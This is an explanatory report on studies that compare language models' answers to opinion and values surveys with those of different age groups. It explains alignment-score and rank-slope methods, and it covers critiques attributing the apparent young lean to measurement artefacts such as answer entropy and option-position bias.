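# Age and generational skew in the values language models express

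## How surveys are used to place a language model among age groups

Large language models are the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give them the multiple-choice questions that polling organisations give the public, such as whether divorce is wrong or how much religion matters in life. The models usually answer, and the researchers then look for the people whose answers come closest. Most of this work concerns politics or nationality, but some concerns age. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers on values lean toward those of younger adults.

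Researchers can place a language model among age groups by comparing its answers to a survey question with each group's answers. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,605 adults whether viewing pornography is morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 45% of adults under 30 called it wrong, compared with 67% of those aged 65 and over. If a researcher asked a model the same question a hundred times and it answered "morally wrong" thirty times, its 30% would be 15 points from the younger group's figure and 37 from the older group's. The researcher could then say that the model "answers like the young". That phrase describes only the distances between the percentages, and it would be true even if the model had no beliefs.

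A model can be closest to the young even when it matches them poorly. The imaginary model's 30% is lower than the figure for any age group in Pew's survey, so the model is closest to the young but not very close to anyone. Liu and colleagues found cases where a real model's answers were far from those of every age group, and they chose to study whether models leaned younger or older rather than the absolute distance.

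### The three surveys

The evidence on age rests mostly on three surveys. One is Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew polls repeatedly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of the panel's pre-2023 polls into a test set for models. The test set has 1,498 questions on subjects from guns to automation, with people's answers broken down by 60 demographic groups.

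The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Liu and colleagues used answers from about 94,000 people in 62 countries, sorted into 13 categories of value and six age bands from 18–24 to 65 and over. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) caution that part of the fieldwork took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the survey's questions and results are probably in models' training data because it is old and widely published.

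Wightman and colleagues therefore used 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey. The survey's eleventh wave, from 2023 and 2024, covered 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. Of the 47 questions, 21 form a short version of a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each of these describes an imaginary person who cares about something, such as tradition or safety, and respondents rate how much that person is like them.

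### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Santurkar and colleagues gave models each question with lettered options, looked up the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next item in the text, and rescaled those probabilities to sum to one. A single prompt then yields a full spread of answers, comparable to the percentages in a poll. They left the option of refusing to answer out of this calculation and compared refusals separately. Because the layout of a prompt can affect a model's answers, they also repeated the analysis with different templates and option orders.

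The other way is to collect many replies from the model and count them. Wightman and colleagues put each question 20 times to ten commercial models and took the most common reply as the model's answer. This discards more of the variation in replies for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on about 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Refusals ranged from under 1% of replies for one Mistral model to about 21% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the main comparison leaves out eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Liu and colleagues instead wrote eight versions of each prompt and averaged the results. On 95.5% of questions, more than half of the eight versions produced the same option or neighbouring ones.

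Researchers also have to choose which kind of model to question. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it from the internet. Companies then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant by training it further on example answers or on people's ratings of answers. In this report, "raters" means both the people who write the examples and those who rate the answers. The chatbots that the public uses are fine-tuned. Santurkar and colleagues tested four base models and five fine-tuned ones on the same questions, which let them compare the two kinds.

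Finally, the prompt may or may not assign the model an identity. An identity prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an American aged between 55 and 64. Without one, the model gives its default answers, and a claim that a model leans young is about those answers.

### The alignment score

With two spreads of answers in hand, one from the model and one from a group of people, a researcher needs a single number for how well they match. The usual choice is the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues, an average over all the questions asked:

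alignment score = average over questions of [ 1 − WD / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of options, excluding refusal. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other when the options are placed in order, one step apart. Moving a tenth of the answers by one step adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two steps adds 0.2. The distance is largest, at N − 1, when all the answers must move from one end to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

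Researchers use this measure because it accounts for the order of the answer options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". Measures that ignore order would treat both answers as equally far from the group's.

This worked example uses the pornography question and an invented model. The figures for people come from the detailed tables in the *Appendix* to Evans and Corichi (2026), with one share rounded up so that the row sums to 100.

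| | Morally wrong | Not a moral issue | Morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Ages 18–29 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Ages 65 and over | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The model's row becomes that of the young if 15 points move from the middle to "wrong" and 1 point moves from the middle to "acceptable". Every move is one step long, so WD is 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16. With three options, N − 1 is 2, and the score is 1 − 0.16/2 = 0.92. The model's row becomes that of the old if 37 points move from the middle to "wrong" and 11 move from "acceptable" to the middle. WD is then 0.48 and the score is 0.76, which is lower than the model's score with the young.

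This calculation places "not a moral issue" midway between the other two answers, which is debatable. Santurkar and colleagues similarly place hedging options such as "neither" at the average of the rest. If the answers are instead kept in the order Pew prints them, with "not a moral issue" at the far end, the two scores become 0.845 and 0.685. The young still have the higher score, but both scores change by more than 0.07 even though the survey answers are the same.

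The same arithmetic explains why gaps between scores look so small. The young and the old in the table score 0.83 with each other, on a question that divides them unusually sharply. These distances obey the triangle inequality (going by way of a third point is never shorter than going direct), so a model's scores for two groups can't differ by more than the distance between the groups. Here the limit is 0.17, and the invented model's gap of 0.16 nearly reaches it. Over hundreds of questions, many of which hardly divide the ages, the limit is far lower. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scores 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with people who call themselves very conservative, a difference of only 0.06 between groups that disagree about a great deal.

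Scores from different papers do not always share a scale. Wightman and colleagues compare the model's most common answer with each respondent's answer and divide the difference by N, while Santurkar and colleagues divide by N − 1. When a model has one fixed answer, averaging over the people in a group gives the same result as the formula above apart from that divisor. Dividing by N means the score on a three-option question cannot fall below one third. Liu and colleagues use each group's average answer instead of the alignment score, so a group that splits between two extremes can look identical to one that agrees on the middle.

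### How far people's values differ by age

A model can lean toward an age group only to the extent that age groups disagree. Age groups in the United States disagree on moral questions, though not always in the direction one would guess. Pew asked about 15 kinds of behaviour in two surveys in spring 2025, the one already mentioned and another of 8,937 adults in May. The table gives the figures Evans and Corichi report for ten of these behaviours.

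| Share calling it morally wrong | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing pornography | 45% | 67% |
| Homosexuality | 30% | 46% |
| Having an abortion | 40% | 49% |
| Ending one's life with a doctor's help | 33% | 39% |
| Married people having an affair | 89% | 91% |
| Using contraceptives | 13% | 5% |
| Getting a divorce | 28% | 18% |
| The death penalty | 43% | 29% |
| Spanking children | 35% | 18% |
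| Being extremely rich | 33% | 10% |

Across all 15 subjects on Pew's list, the average gap between the youngest and oldest people is 10 points. Older people are stricter about pornography and homosexuality. Younger people are stricter about extreme wealth, the physical punishment of children and, perhaps unexpectedly, divorce and contraception. Whether a permissive model is closer to younger or older people therefore depends on which subjects the researcher asks about. A model that never called anything on the list wrong would be closer to the young on six subjects and to the over-65s on nine, and about two points closer to the over-65s over the whole list.

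The Survey Center on American Life (2025) found a similar age gap on abortion, which 44% of adults under 30 and 52% of seniors consider wrong at least most of the time. It calls the generational divide modest. Party often divides Americans more than age does. Republicans and Democrats are 39 points apart on homosexuality and 47 apart on abortion, compared with age gaps of 16 and 9 points. Part of the age gap on homosexuality reflects party differences, since it shrinks to 11 points within each party. On pornography, however, the age gap is larger among Democrats (26 points) than in the country as a whole.

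Psychologists who study more broadly what people consider important in life find fairly consistently that tradition, conformity and security matter more to older people. Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020), in *Age and Gender Differences*, tested this on 21,362 people in 20 countries. Vilar's doctoral thesis, *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values* (2020), which contains the study, reports regressions based on people's ratings of each value from 1 to 7. Age had its largest coefficient, 0.178, for obedience and tradition, compared with 0.107 for health, stability and survival. Excitement (−0.045) and worldly success (−0.063) mattered less to older people. The rise in tradition and security flattened out after about age 40, and the pattern changed little from country to country. Vilar calls the differences "small but significant". Some of the countries had few respondents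 over 65, and the figure for tradition leaves religion out because the researchers dropped the question on religiosity, which did not work in the same way across countries.

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive measure of the size of age differences in values. The study used people's values to predict their ages, with 80,814 respondents between 18 and 75. Four broad values, such as "conservation" (tradition, conformity and security together), accounted for about 4% of the variation in age, and all 20 separate questions accounted for about 12%. Given all 20 answers from two randomly chosen people, a statistical model identified the older one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy reached 70% only for pairs more than 20 years apart.

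In that study, the question most strongly linked to age was about being successful, which mattered more to younger people. Tradition mattered more to older people, but this link was weaker, and religion had no detectable link to age after controlling for the other answers. The respondents were far from representative of the public, since they came from an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters and their average age was 27.5. The researchers got similar results from an age-balanced subsample, but it included no one over 50, so the study is especially weak evidence about people over 65. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites several analyses of the European Social Survey in which older people also lean toward conservation and away from power and achievement.

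### Age, cohort and period

People of 25 and people of 70 can differ in their values for more than one reason. An age effect is a difference due to stage of life. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found age effects in German panels that followed the same people for years. People's values kept changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. A cohort effect is a lasting difference due to when people were born. For example, people who grew up during a war may stay cautious all their lives. A period effect changes the values of people of all ages at about the same time, as an economic crisis or a pandemic might.

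These three are hard to pull apart because a simple identity ties them together:

birth year = survey year − age

Someone who was 70 when Pew asked about pornography in 2025 was born around 1955. If that person objects to pornography, the reason may be their age or the time they grew up in, and researchers can't determine which from one survey wave. Pollsters can't survey 70-year-olds born in 1985 until 2055, and by then the historical period will have changed too.

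## The case that models lean toward the young

Researchers can see which age group a model's answers resemble even when they can't tell an age effect from a cohort effect. Early studies that sorted their results by age found that the answers usually came closest to those of younger adults. The models in these studies all date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings describe systems in use in 2022 and 2023.

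### Base models and the American public

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They used questions that Pew had asked between 2017 and 2021, which cover opinions on current affairs as well as moral values. The table shows how closely the default answers of the four base models matched the answers of each of Pew's four age groups.

| Alignment score with | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
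|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Ages 30–49 | 0.823 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Ages 50–64 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Ages 65 and over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.792 |

In all four models, the score falls at every step from the youngest group to the oldest. There are 24 ways to rank four groups, so a model whose scores had nothing to do with age would produce this order about one time in 24. The four results aren't independent, because all the models learned from internet text and answered the same questions. But the models come from two companies, and the largest, j1-jumbo, has about 500 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, ada, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one company's methods or one size of model.

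For davinci, the original GPT-3, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is about as wide as its gaps across ideology and income. Its best and worst scores are 0.024 apart among ideological groups, which run from very conservative to very liberal, and also 0.024 apart among income groups. Men and women differ by only 0.003, and US regions by 0.008. Of the traits one might expect to matter, only religion produces a clearly wider spread, with 0.040 between Roman Catholics and Orthodox Christians.

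In all four models, at least 60% of the total drop in score occurs between people aged 50 to 64 and those 65 and over. Davinci's score, for example, falls by 0.010 between the youngest group and people aged 50 to 64, then by another 0.015 for people 65 and over. The models match people over 65 worse than everyone else, more than they favour people in their twenties. All four also score highest with people who have never married and lowest with the widowed. An age gap would produce this pattern, since widowed people are mostly old and never-married people are often young, but these scores come from the same respondents and add little independent evidence.

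Santurkar and colleagues conclude that all nine models represent people over 65 poorly, along with widowed people and Mormons. This conclusion concerns how low the scores are, though the gap between old and young nearly disappears in OpenAI's fine-tuned models. The models also match young people poorly. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the test set is closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models is. Most of the models match the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

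A model that matches the young best across all 1,498 questions may match another age group best on particular subjects. Santurkar and colleagues divided the questions into 23 topics and checked how often the group that a model matched best overall was also its best match on a single topic. Averaged over traits such as income, ideology and religion, this happened about 56% of the time for davinci and about 62% for ada.

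*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, programs that developers use during fine-tuning to score a model's answers as human raters would, on 493 of the same questions. Elle had each reward model score every option for each question, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of the 60 groups. The seven differed a great deal in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the age groups in much the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of reward models was 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. With four age groups, two rankings have a correlation of 0.8 if they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring groups. The average was only 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity. This supports the idea that different systems share an ordering by age, but not that the young come first, since the correlation would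 be just as high if all seven reward models put the over-65s first.

### How Liu and colleagues turned answers into a slope

Liu and colleagues studied age specifically. They argue that a model with the values of a tech-savvy person may respond less sympathetically to older users, though they say this harm needs further validation. Their study differs from the work on Pew's polls in its survey, measure and models, so there is no reason to expect a lean that came only from Pew's choice of questions to reappear in it.

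The study tested six models: the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, a related OpenAI model that it calls InstructGPT, and four open models (Mistral, Vicuna, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2). Most of the six had been fine-tuned. The study used the World Values Survey without ten questions that only someone with a demographic identity could answer, which left 249 questions in 13 categories. The categories range from 6 questions on economic values to 49 on trust and membership of organisations.

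For each question, the researchers calculated the average answer of each age group in each country, leaving out people who said they didn't know. One question, for example, asks people to rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Together, a group's averages on all the questions in a category form a list of numbers. Six age groups in 62 countries make 372 such lists for people.

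The researchers made the model's own list by averaging its replies to eight versions of each prompt, counting refusals as missing. On 56.3% of the questions, the eight versions did not all produce the same answer. On 45 questions, no answer came from four or more versions, so the model's average combines conflicting replies. Those 45 included questions about economic equality and sexual freedom, on which people of different ages might well disagree.

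Many of the survey's questions overlap. If groups that accept abortion also tend to accept divorce, the two questions partly measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues therefore put all the answers on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces many related measurements with a few combinations that capture as much of the variation between groups as possible. They kept three combinations per category, which on average preserved at least 72% of the variation. They could then represent the model and each age group in each country as points in three-dimensional space.

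They could then measure the straight-line distance from the model to each of a country's six age groups. They ranked the distances from 1 (nearest) to 6 (farthest) and fitted a straight line to the ranks. Here is an example with invented distances.

| | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of age group (i) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Distance from model | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
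| Rank (r) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = sum of (i − 3.5)(r − 3.5) ÷ sum of (i − 3.5)²

Both i and r have an average of 3.5, which is why that number appears twice. The six products in the numerator are 6.25, 2.25, −0.25, −0.25, 2.25 and 6.25, which add up to 16.5. The denominator is 17.5 for any set of six age groups. The slope is therefore 16.5 ÷ 17.5, or about 0.94.

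The slope would be 1 if the ranks ran from 1 for the youngest group to 6 for the oldest, and −1 if they ran in reverse. A positive slope means the model is closer to younger people, and a slope near zero means the ranks have little to do with age. Because the slope is calculated from ranks, it does not measure how much closer the model is to one group than to another.

### Results by category and country

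Across the six models, Liu and colleagues found a general lean toward younger Americans. They calculated a p-value for each of the 78 slopes (six models in 13 categories), which is the probability of getting a slope at least that steep, in either direction, if the ranks were unrelated to age. They marked the 46 slopes with p-values below 0.1. If the tests were independent and age made no difference, about 8 would fall below 0.1 by chance.

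We can also work out how steep the slopes are from their p-values, because six ranks can produce only a limited number of slopes. A slope of 0.94, as in the invented example, always has a p-value of 0.005. Eighteen slopes have smaller p-values, which is possible only if they are exactly 1 or −1, with the ranks following age in perfect order. Randomly shuffled ranks would fall in perfect order, in either direction, about once in 360 attempts.

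| Category of question | Models with p below 0.1 (of 6) | Models with ranks in perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 5 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 5 |
| Happiness and well-being | 5 | 0 |
| Corruption | 5 | 0 |
| Political culture and regimes | 4 | 3 |
| Migration | 4 | 1 |
| Religious values | 4 | 0 |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 3 | 1 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 3 | 0 |
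| Political interest and participation | 2 | 2 |
| Economic values | 2 | 1 |
| Postmaterialism | 1 | 0 |
| Science and technology | 1 | 0 |

Postmaterialism is the political scientists' term for putting free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices.

These counts are too high to put down to luck, but comparing them with chance makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The six models answered the same questions, and the researchers compared them with the same Americans, so the tests are far from independent. Neighbouring age groups also tend to think alike, which makes orderly ranks more likely than in a random shuffle.

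A p-value also doesn't give the direction of a slope, since slopes of 0.94 and −0.94 have the same p-value. Five of the six slopes in the happiness category meet the standard, yet Liu and colleagues name happiness and well-being as an exception to the lean toward the young, so some of the five probably point toward older people. Outside that category, 41 of 72 slopes meet the standard. The evidence that most of those 41 point toward the young is the researchers' own summary of the slopes for the United States, which keeps the positive and negative signs.

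The categories also differ in how much they reveal about values. All six models have a steep slope on the ethical questions, such as the one on abortion, which are the kind most people have in mind when they talk about a generation gap in values. The slope for security is just as consistent, but that category includes a question about how secure respondents feel these days. Younger and older people may answer it differently because their lives differ, and a language model has no neighbourhood to feel safe in. The same is true of the question about how happy respondents are. The ethical questions are therefore better evidence of a lean in values than the security questions, and the exception for happiness counts for less against it.

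The two OpenAI models have the fewest slopes that meet the standard of the six models. ChatGPT has them in six categories and InstructGPT in five, compared with eight to ten for the open models. This fits the small age gaps in the OpenAI fine-tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, although counting slopes is a crude way to compare models.

The case for a young lean is persuasive because the two studies agree about the United States despite using different surveys and measures and having no model in common. One compared full distributions of answers to questions about American public life, and its clearest result is for base models. The other compared average answers to an international questionnaire, mostly from fine-tuned models. A flaw in either survey or either measure could explain one of the results, but explaining both would take two separate flaws that each favoured the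 young.

The evidence is thinner outside the United States. Liu and colleagues used data from 62 countries to find their three components, but they chart the ranks for only ten and comment on four. In China, as in the United States, the models were closer to younger people in most categories. The lean was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. Age groups in those countries may give more similar answers, in which case small differences would decide the order and the ranks would scatter. The ranks can't confirm this because they don't show how large the differences are.

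Some of the models' answers are far from those of every age group, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning on people's preferences is the cause. Such training may make a model's answers more extreme than most people's, so that it answers as an extreme atheist would, for example. In a country where the young are less religious than the old, that model's answers on religious questions would be closest to those of the young but still far from the typical young person's.

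### Moral judgements from online volunteers

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people of different ages using ratings of everyday actions rather than opinion polls. The researchers recruited 612 volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers rated how acceptable they found actions from a set of 300, such as telling a woman what to do or going to church. GPT-4 and Delphi, an earlier model for moral judgements, judged the same 300 actions. For each age group, the researchers averaged the volunteers' ratings of each action and calculated their correlation with each model's judgements, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

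| Age of volunteers | Number of ratings | Correlation with GPT-4 | Correlation with Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 3,360 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 30–40 | 870 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 40–50 | 655 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 50–60 | 308 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 60–70 | 204 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 70–80 | 68 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both models agree most with people in their twenties. Santy and colleagues conclude that the models and datasets they examined align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. At first sight, this evidence strongly supports a young lean because it comes from a different task and from people in many countries.

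The rating counts in the table's second column weaken this evidence considerably. The volunteers gave about 18 ratings each on average, so the 204 ratings from people in their sixties may have come from about 11 people, and the 68 from people in their seventies from about four. Santy and colleagues warn that results from so few people may not hold for a whole group.

Small groups also lower the correlation, even if the old and the young agree with the model equally well. People in their twenties gave about 14 ratings per action, so individual quirks largely average out. People in their sixties gave fewer than one rating per action, so most of their "averages" are a single person's opinion. Given how far the volunteers agreed with one another, replacing an average of 14 ratings with a single rating would by itself lower the correlation by roughly a quarter. GPT-4's correlation is only about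 a seventh lower for people in their sixties than for people in their twenties. The correlation also tracks group size about as well as it tracks age. It drops sharply at 30, where the number of ratings falls from 4,066 to 870, and then hardly declines until 70. The results fit the claim that models lean young, but they could look much the same without such a lean.

In the same study's second task, 484 volunteers judged whether 300 social media-style posts were hate speech. GPT-4's correlation was higher with people in their seventies (0.85) than with people in their twenties (0.42), the reverse of a young lean. But the figure for people in their seventies comes from only 24 ratings, so it is no better as evidence about older people in general than the low figures in the first task are.

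The case that models lean toward the young therefore depends mainly on the Pew and World Values Survey comparisons, which group people by age without controlling for their other traits. Wightman and colleagues have since compared models with people on several social traits at once, which makes it possible to assess how much age matters relative to the others.

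## The case that the skew comes from the measurement

The Pew and World Values Survey comparisons measure how far a model's answers are from those of each age group, but they don't show why one group is closer than another. The model may have absorbed that group's views in training, or it may answer in a way that has little to do with the questions and happens to be close to that group's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation and apply it to the poor match with people over 65.

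### A preference for the letter A

The researchers gave 43 language models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base models and fine-tuned ones such as GPT-4. The questions ask for facts about a person, such as their sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model has no true answers, but the researchers could compare its answers with those of about 3.2 million people. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they read off the probabilities that each model gave to the lettered options.

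They first looked at entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the options:

entropy = −(sum over options of p × log p) ÷ log k

Here p is the share of answers that an option receives and k is the number of options. Entropy is 1 when every option is equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Americans divide almost evenly on the question about sex, so its entropy is close to 1. Nearly everyone answers "no" to the question about giving birth, so its entropy is low. The base models' entropy hardly changed between these questions and depended mainly on model size, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly.

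Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. The researchers shuffled the answers among the letters, so that "A" sometimes stood for "male" and sometimes for "female". A model that responded only to the content would choose A half the time. All the models showed a substantial bias toward A, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias was about as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models.

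In a further test on some of the base models, the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins English sentences even more often than "A". The small models then preferred "I". When the labels were letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the models relied more on an option's position in the list.

To remove these preferences, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated "adjusted answers" by averaging each model's answers over all the possible orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders where there were too many. For example, a model that always chooses A has adjusted answers of 25% for each option on a four-option question, because each option is labeled A in a quarter of the orders. The base models' adjusted answers were almost this even on every question, whatever the model's size, so the content of the questions had almost no effect on them.

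Fine-tuned models' adjusted answers varied more from question to question but weren't generally closer to the census. Fine-tuning clearly reduced the distance to the census only in the larger models. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the population's than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### How an even spread of answers produces an age gap

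A model whose answers don't depend on the questions can still appear to lean toward an age group. The table shows how two invented groups of people and two invented models answer a question with four ordered options, with alignment scores calculated as before.

| | First option | Second | Third | Fourth | Score with older people | Score with younger people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
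| Younger people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Model that always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of ordered answers is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. The older group's running totals are 60%, 85% and 95%, and the even model's are 25%, 50% and 75%. The gaps are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20, which add up to 0.90. Dividing by 3 gives 0.30, so the score is 0.70. For the younger group, the gaps add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.83.

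Each model would answer every four-option question the same way, so neither holds a view that belongs to any age. Yet the first leans young and the second leans old, each by 0.13, the largest lean possible between these two groups. If the survey listed the options in reverse order, the second model would score 0.20 with older people and 0.33 with younger people, so it would lean young instead.

The even model scores higher with the younger group because that group's answers are more evenly spread, with an entropy of 0.92 compared with 0.75 for the older group. The same happens with Pew's real figures on pornography. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would score 0.88 with adults under 30 and 0.71 with people aged 65 and over. That gap is slightly larger than the one for the invented model used earlier to illustrate the score.

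Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In the census data, divided by state, models consistently came closest to the populations with the highest entropy. They repeated the test with the Pew questions and 60 demographic groups that Santurkar and colleagues had used. People over 65 gave answers further from an even spread than any other age group, and the widowed were furthest among the marital groups. People with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics were closest to an even spread among the groups for their traits, and Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models match these groups best. A single explanation therefore fits the results for age, marital status, income, ideology and religion, which is much stronger evidence than a fit with age alone. All the models in this second test were also closer to an even spread than to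 any of the 60 groups.

Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, which deals with the preference for A. This doesn't answer the objection, because the link between a group's entropy and its match with models appeared both before and after the adjustment.

The argument has two gaps when applied to age. First, the researchers left OpenAI's models out of the rerun on Pew's questions because of the cost, and none of their 43 models came from AI21 Labs, so they tested none of the base models whose scores fell steadily with age in the study by Santurkar and colleagues. Second, the finding about people over 65 explains only the bottom of that ranking. Adults under 30 scored slightly higher than people aged 30 to 49, and entropy would explain this only if the youngest adults' answers were the most evenly spread.

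Even if entropy explains the whole pattern, the models' answers are still closer to those of the young. The objection is to what researchers infer from this. If base models match the over-65s poorly because older Americans agree with one another more on Pew's questions, the poor match is not evidence of whose writing the models learned from. The same models would appear to lean old on a survey whose questions divided older people more than younger ones.

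### What the rank slope leaves out

Liu and colleagues used average answers rather than full distributions, so entropy does not affect their results in the same way. Their method has a related weakness, though, because a model that answers at random will average near the middle of the scale, closest to whichever group's average is nearest the middle.

The table applies the rank slope to the survey's question about whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The averages for people are invented, and for simplicity the example uses one question instead of a whole category.

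| | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65+ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average answer | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | |
| Distance from a model that answers at random (average 5.5) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Distance from a model that always answers 10 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Distance from a model that always answers 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | −1 |

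The first model is close to young people and the second is far from everyone, but both get a perfect slope of 1 because the slope depends only on the order of the distances. When people's answers run in order from young to old, any model beyond the young end gets this slope, however far away it is.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ranks ignore the size of the gaps. They reply that the ranks do not exaggerate negligible differences, because a statistical test found significant differences between age groups in each of eight countries. But with hundreds or thousands of respondents in each country, a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter to anyone using a chatbot.

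A perfect slope is also much less surprising than the one-in-360 chance for shuffled ranks implies. Imagine the six age groups were evenly spaced along a straight line in the three-dimensional space that Liu and colleagues used. A model in a random direction from the middle of the line, at four times the line's length, would get a slope of exactly 1 or −1 about 90% of the time, because from nearly every direction at that distance, the groups' distances from the model rise or fall steadily with age. Real age groups aren't so neatly arranged, but the 18 perfect slopes in the study may show mainly that people's values change steadily with age and that the models are far from all of them.

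The direction of the slopes is more informative. If distant models ended up on either side at random, about half of the slopes would point toward older people, but most of the US slopes point toward the young. Something must push the models to that side in many categories. It could be the content of their training, or older Americans' averages may be further from the middle of the scale. A dummy model that always answered at the midpoint could have separated these possibilities, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

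### Answers that change with the wording

Liu and colleagues used eight versions of each prompt. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, though at least six of the eight agreed on 68.1%. The researchers considered the average usable because the answers mostly fell on the same option or neighbouring ones.

A shift to a neighbouring option is sizeable compared with the gaps between age groups. In the four-option example above, older people's average answer is 1.6 and younger people's is 2.0. If four of the eight versions of a prompt moved a model's answer by one option, its average would move by 0.5, more than the 0.4 gap between the groups.

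Random variation of this kind can scatter the ranks, but it can't by itself make model after model lean young, as a consistent bias toward certain option positions could. The eight versions changed the question numbers, the way the options were written out and the instructions for replying, but they kept the options in the survey's order. Averaging across them would therefore not remove a bias toward options near the start of the list.

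Forcing a model to choose can also change its answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten fine-tuned models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements about politics, religion and personal morality. Each statement has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Ten of the twelve earlier studies the paper reviewed used prompts meant to make models pick an option.

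Without a prompt that forced a choice, all ten models often failed to pick an answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time, and four models gave none. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies that the researchers examined, the model said it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The method of Santurkar and colleagues also forces a choice, since it counts only the lettered options.

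Röttger and colleagues then changed single words in the prompt for two models that usually complied. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement.

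That pattern matters for research on age because agreeing with a moral statement can be the stricter or the more permissive answer, depending on the wording. If older people agree more often that sex outside marriage is immoral, a model that agrees in a multiple-choice test but disagrees in a blog post will look older on the test and younger in the post. Röttger and colleagues did not sort their results by age, so the pattern could either increase or reduce the measured young lean. They recommend that researchers make claims about particular uses of a model rather than about its values in general.

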